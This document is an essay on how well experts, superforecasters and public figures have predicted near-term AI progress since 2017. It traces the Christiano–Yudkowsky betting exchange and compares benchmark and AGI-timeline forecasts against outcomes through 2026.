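In September 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), made a similar demand of Yudkowsky in a written conversation. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy along fairly smooth trends, with world output doubling over four years before it ever doubled in one. Yudkowsky expected AGI to arrive more abruptly, and argued that events such as DeepMind's program winning at Go kept surprising people who thought like Christiano. Christiano replied that if Yudkowsky understood the world better, he should be able to predict it better. He offered to bet on benchmark scores, the economic value of language models, robotics, wages or any other topic Yudkowsky chose.

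Yudkowsky mostly declined, writing, "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days." "End of days" was their name for the upheaval that AGI would bring. He would make the same forecast as a good general forecaster for any particular trend over the next few years. He expected some trends to break sharply upwards but couldn't say which, just as he couldn't have picked out Go in 2015. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, another participant, pointed out that he could bet on the number of breaks across a basket of trends. Christiano was willing to bet if anyone could find a way to count the breaks, but they didn't settle on one.

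Yudkowsky did offer a few weaker predictions. He expected machines to take less and less time to go from first being competent at a narrow task to beating the best people at it. He also said that spending more than $50 billion on a single AGI project would be slight evidence for Christiano's view.

Yudkowsky then asked his old question again. If Christiano was right, there should be "some least impressive thing" that could not happen before the four-year doubling. Christiano promptly named several, including prototype factories that could build further factories in under two years, and automated researchers that could run the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human help. Yudkowsky didn't expect self-building factories until after AGI, so that answer gave him little chance of proving Christiano wrong. Christiano could still be proved right, because he expected such factories before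 AGI, though not before the four-year doubling. Yudkowsky agreed that if a company were preparing to build one, the world would clearly be the kind Christiano described. An expert can answer the question promptly and still risk very little if the feat is impressive enough.

By February 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano had identified one specific disagreement, over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano says they also looked for things Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky too could risk a surprising prediction. They found no clear disagreement of this kind that would be settled before AGI arrived. This was a harder test than the one Yudkowsky had set the panel, because Christiano also had to disagree with the prediction.

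Yudkowsky's defence is that he was claiming ignorance. When he said that the final approach to AGI might begin in 2022, he meant that he couldn't rule it out, and he thought that whoever found the world more orderly should make the predictions. This is consistent with his 2017 essay, which criticised the panel for being confident about timing. But he was confident that AGI would arrive abruptly, and Christiano found it odd that such a deep truth about AI should have so few consequences that anyone could check beforehand. Yudkowsky had been thinking about AGI for two decades and could defend his theory at length, yet he had hardly any near-term predictions. Either this lack of predictions should lower confidence in his theory, or an expert can have a serious model of AI's future and still have little to say about the next two years.

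## How well people have answered such questions since 2017

Since Yudkowsky's panel, many people have made numerical forecasts about the near future of AI, usually in writing and with time to think. Their records help to settle disputes over whether informed people can tell what AI won't do in the next couple of years, and whether those who can deserve more trust about the next ten years.

### The question about GPT-4

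In August 2022 a user of the internet forum LessWrong adapted Yudkowsky's question, asking for the least impressive thing that GPT-4, OpenAI's next language model, would be unable to do. More than twenty people answered, many with a probability, so people can answer the question when they don't have to reply on the spot. But this version was easier, because OpenAI released GPT-4 only seven months later, in March 2023, and the forecasters had to rule out what one model could do rather than what any laboratory might achieve by any technique.

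| GPT-4 will be unable to... | Confidence | Outcome at release |
|---|---|---|
| Respond within about a second on a home gaming computer | Over 99% | Almost certainly held, though OpenAI never released the model for anyone to try |
| Contribute to the core cognitive tasks of AI programming | 95% | Unsettled: it wrote useful code, but nobody had defined "core" |
| Give today's date | 90% | Held for the model alone, though an application can supply the date |
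| Learn an unfamiliar game as complex as chess from written rules and play as well as an average human beginner | 90% | Probably held: it often made illegal moves even in ordinary chess |
| Recognise a figure, letter or number drawn in text characters | 85% | Mostly held: it misread most such drawings |
| Reverse short strings of English text | 65% | Unsettled: the forecast set no length or error rate |

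Four of these forecasts have a fairly clear outcome, and all four were correct. If the stated confidence was exactly right and the forecasts were independent, the chance of all four being correct was about 68%, so the result is consistent with good calibration but is only weak evidence of it. Two of the four were also safe for reasons that have little to do with AI progress, because a model without a clock can't determine the date and a home computer can't run a very large model quickly.

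Some of the answers about gaps in understanding did worse. One person expected GPT-4 to fail if told to assume that "mouse" means "world" and then asked whether a mouse or a rat is bigger. Another reader tried this on GPT-3, and it chose the mouse 2 times out of 15 with the instruction and never without it. The reader thought this hinted that GPT-4 might do it reliably. GPT-4 generally had no trouble with instructions of this kind, but the original forecast didn't include a probability, so it can't be used to assess calibration.

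In *gpt-4 prediction*, nostalgebraist (2022) was tempted to answer "Morse code", which no earlier GPT model could read, but decided against it. He expected such models to learn it at some size and had no reason to think that GPT-4 would be too small. Abilities had emerged in an order with little relation to how hard the tasks seem to people. GPT-3 had to be larger to learn simple arithmetic than to become a highly skilled translator. He concluded that whether his guess came true would reveal nothing about him or GPT-4.

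Lack of evidence is a better defence of the panel's silence than stage fright, because he had plenty of time and no audience waiting. But he then made a much broader negative forecast, that GPT-4 "won't be very useful". He expected businesses to use it for roughly the same kinds of work as GPT-3, and in roughly the same amounts, for at least a year. He added that either this prediction or OpenAI's projection of dramatic revenue growth would come true, but not both. OpenAI's revenue then grew even faster than it had projected. He had declined to make a small claim and then got a large one wrong, which is close to what Yudkowsky suspected of the panel.

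### Contests with fixed rules

Forecasting contests avoid most of the arguments about wording, and they include forecasts of what won't happen even when nobody asks for them. For example, someone who gives a 90% credible interval for a test score, with 5% on each side, is 95% sure that the score won't exceed the top of the interval.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI's progress on four standard tests, or benchmarks. About 60 or 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached by 30 June in each of the next four years. On MATH, a collection of mathematics competition problems, the best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, but the score in June 2022 was already 50.3%. The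 2022 scores on both MATH and MMLU, a set of exam questions from school to professional level, were above the forecasters' 90% intervals, so two of the four implied forecasts of what AI would not achieve had failed within a year.

The forecasters were unlucky that the MATH result came out on the day of the deadline. Hypermind's software also limited how wide an interval they could enter, and the average prize was only about $80 per benchmark. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, for a MATH forecast without the limit on intervals. Its members were forecasting the score for 2026, and the June 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of their range.

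Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The results fell at his 41st percentile on MATH and his 66th on MMLU. The crowd at Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he notes that he has only two results, but he became more optimistic about experts. A year earlier, informal conversations had led him to think they were worse than the forecasters. But AI experts in another contest, who had to write down numbers and were offered a small reward for accuracy, seemed to do better than practised forecasters. He therefore trusts experts' formal forecasts more than their casual remarks. If he is right, the panel's opening statements are a poor guide to what its members could have predicted with some effort.

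That other contest was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with excellent records at predicting world events). It produced a negative forecast much like the one Yudkowsky had asked for. In the first round, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. A system reached 69.6% by June 2023. Steinhardt attributes the low forecast to the superforecasters missing the very recent jump to 50.3%, and says they may have run out of time. They raised their forecasts in a later round.

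Even so, their final forecasts were too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave the score eventually reached on MATH a probability of 9.3%, and experts gave it 21.4%. For the score reached on MMLU, the probabilities were 7.2% and 25%. For QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, they were 20.1% and 43.5%.

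Experts were the more accurate group on AI questions, though they too tended to predict slow progress. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical member of either group was no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

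Forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been close over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and fairly close on most other tests. They were far off only on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 300 specialists and about 60 superforecasters. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected AI to solve 33% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That score is rough because it comes from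 solving 5 of only 15 problems.

The same thing happened with a different kind of measure in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The evaluator METR rates models by the longest software tasks they complete with 80% success, measured in the hours a human expert would need. The survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, and asked what the record would be at the end of the year. By 8 May, before the survey closed, METR had published a result close to the median forecast.

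| What was forecast | When | Median or crowd forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | August 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | August 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition, June 2022 | August 2021 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising deliberately altered images, June 2022 | August 2021 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | About a year ahead | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld), end of 2025 | About a year ahead | 60% | 72.6% |
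| Cybench, end of 2025 | About a year ahead | 62% | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, end of 2030 | Late 2025 | 33% | 33% within weeks |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

Only the score on altered images fell short of forecasts. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and also found that most had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was 94% by September 2026. One of his mistakes was to count progress in percentage points.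 He says a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20% on the curve that scores tend to follow.

### Mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky's one clear disagreement was about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2021 Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In the 2022 tournament the experts put it at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

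Yudkowsky came out ahead, but he also thought the event unlikely, and a single result is only weak evidence for his 16% over 8%. Someone who began with even odds on whose view was better should move to two to one in his favour. The superforecasters did worse. They gave a gold by 2025 a probability of 2.3%, so they were almost 98% confident that it wouldn't happen, which is about as firm a negative forecast as Yudkowsky could have wanted from the panel.

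In 2022 the forum users who had discussed GPT-4's least impressive failure also discussed the most impressive thing it had a small chance of doing. One expected an AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem within five years. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven famous problems. Another user, with a background in mathematics, replied that an AI solution would be "truly shocking" even within a decade, and guessed that dominating humanity would be easier for an AI. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

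A year before that, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts. They gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. The 2027 forecast will probably count as correct, though both look too low. The question follows the Clay Institute's rules, which require at least two years between publication and recognition, so a solution from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028.

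Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had noticed this. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute), he explains that he put 2027 at 2% because of the two-year rule, but 2030 at 40%, twice the panel's median. Other panellists gave low numbers because they thought the current kind of AI could not make the necessary conceptual breakthroughs. Fixed resolution criteria prevent disputes about who was right, but under them these panellists may score as well as Mayland for 2027 even if the September 2026 solution proves their reason wrong.

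### Forecasts that were too optimistic

The contests ask mostly about benchmarks, where forecasters tend to underestimate progress, but on other questions forecasters often overestimate it. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on Metaculus with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. About 70% of the final predictions beat a maximally uncertain guess, but the average score was well below Metaculus's usual standard. The experts and superforecasters of 2022 also overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting far cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had in 2024.

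Public figures have also overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026. It marked four as misses, including Geoffrey Hinton's about the end of radiology as a human job and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one success was the prediction of the Olympiad gold. The site picks the most high-profile predictions, so its 20% success rate is a poor guide to forecasters in general. Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen. He and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far.

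Someone who revised every AI forecast to assume faster progress would therefore have predicted AI exam results well but done badly on some of the physical and economic changes that AGI might depend on.

### Two recent answers

People still occasionally answer the question. In a forum exchange after GPT-4's release, Christiano asked a sceptic for something hard that language models wouldn't do soon. The sceptic named finishing the video game *Ocarina of Time* with little practice at Zelda games and no guides, and thought it would probably not happen by 2033. Christiano agreed that it was unlikely soon, but partly because nobody had much reason to attempt it. He guessed a 25% chance within two years if someone made a serious effort. A forecast that AI won't do something can come true because the task is hard or because nobody tries it, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone.

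In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had joined in Christiano's argument with Yudkowsky, made predictions that came closer to answering the original question, though they covered one year instead of two. She predicted, among other things, that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), written with five months of the year left, she recalls deciding that this prediction had clearly failed, then finding the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. Her forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete had looked too low by early March.

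### From short range to long

Forecasters can't build a track record on AGI itself, since it arrives only once, but the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament offers an indirect check. The institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. Nobody can therefore defend a position on long-term risk by pointing out that the best short-range forecasters hold it. The result doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless over longer periods, because nobody yet knows which long-range views are right.

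Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that they had language models draft and then checked and revised. They note that a forecaster may be well calibrated on precise questions about next year's benchmarks and poorly calibrated on vague ones about human-level AI. They also see no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for predicting AGI. These points are reasons for caution, but they do not show how much less skilful forecasts are at ten years than at two.

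Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored some forecasts by the researchers Yudkowsky wrote about. The forecasts were for the nearer-term milestones in the 2016 survey, the one that gave such different dates for all tasks and all occupations. The experts' Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), was 0.21. Lower is better, so they did somewhat better than someone who always answers 50%, who would get 0.25. The scorer doubted that accuracy on these questions is much evidence of accuracy on the longer-term ones.

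One much longer forecast already looks badly wrong. Todd notes that in December 2024, the median estimate of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium kind until about 2054. If the solution of September 2026 is correct, it took less than two years. Yudkowsky had argued that an advance can feel decades away to experts when it is two years away, and the researchers surveyed seem to have been in that position. This is only one case, in a subject where machines can check their own work unusually well, but the forecast was recorded before the result instead of being recalled later in a memoir.

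### Forecasts of AGI in 2026

Experts are now much less sure that AGI is distant than the panel Yudkowsky questioned seems to have been. The spring 2026 LEAP survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the LEAP panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, so the typical expert is about 80% confident that AGI is more than 13 years away.

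Other methods give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s, and that some heads of leading laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. Among the forecasters in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), only Todd moved his date closer during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it closer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also shortened its timelines slightly in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

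In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises their main disagreement as the chance that AI's acceleration of its own research will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Whether such systems arrive in time will be only weak evidence about whose view is better. Starting from even odds and taking Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%, their arrival would raise the probability that Kokotajlo's view is better to 71%, and their failure to arrive would raise the probability that Erdil's is better to 62%.

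Their predictions for 2027 are easier to check. Patel summarises Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence that year, but Kokotajlo was more cautious in the conversation. He said AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, but that it might take until 2028 or 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the large online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. These two predictions answer Yudkowsky's reverse question, about what somebody will achieve, and folding laundry is much like the household chore a panellist ruled out in 2017.
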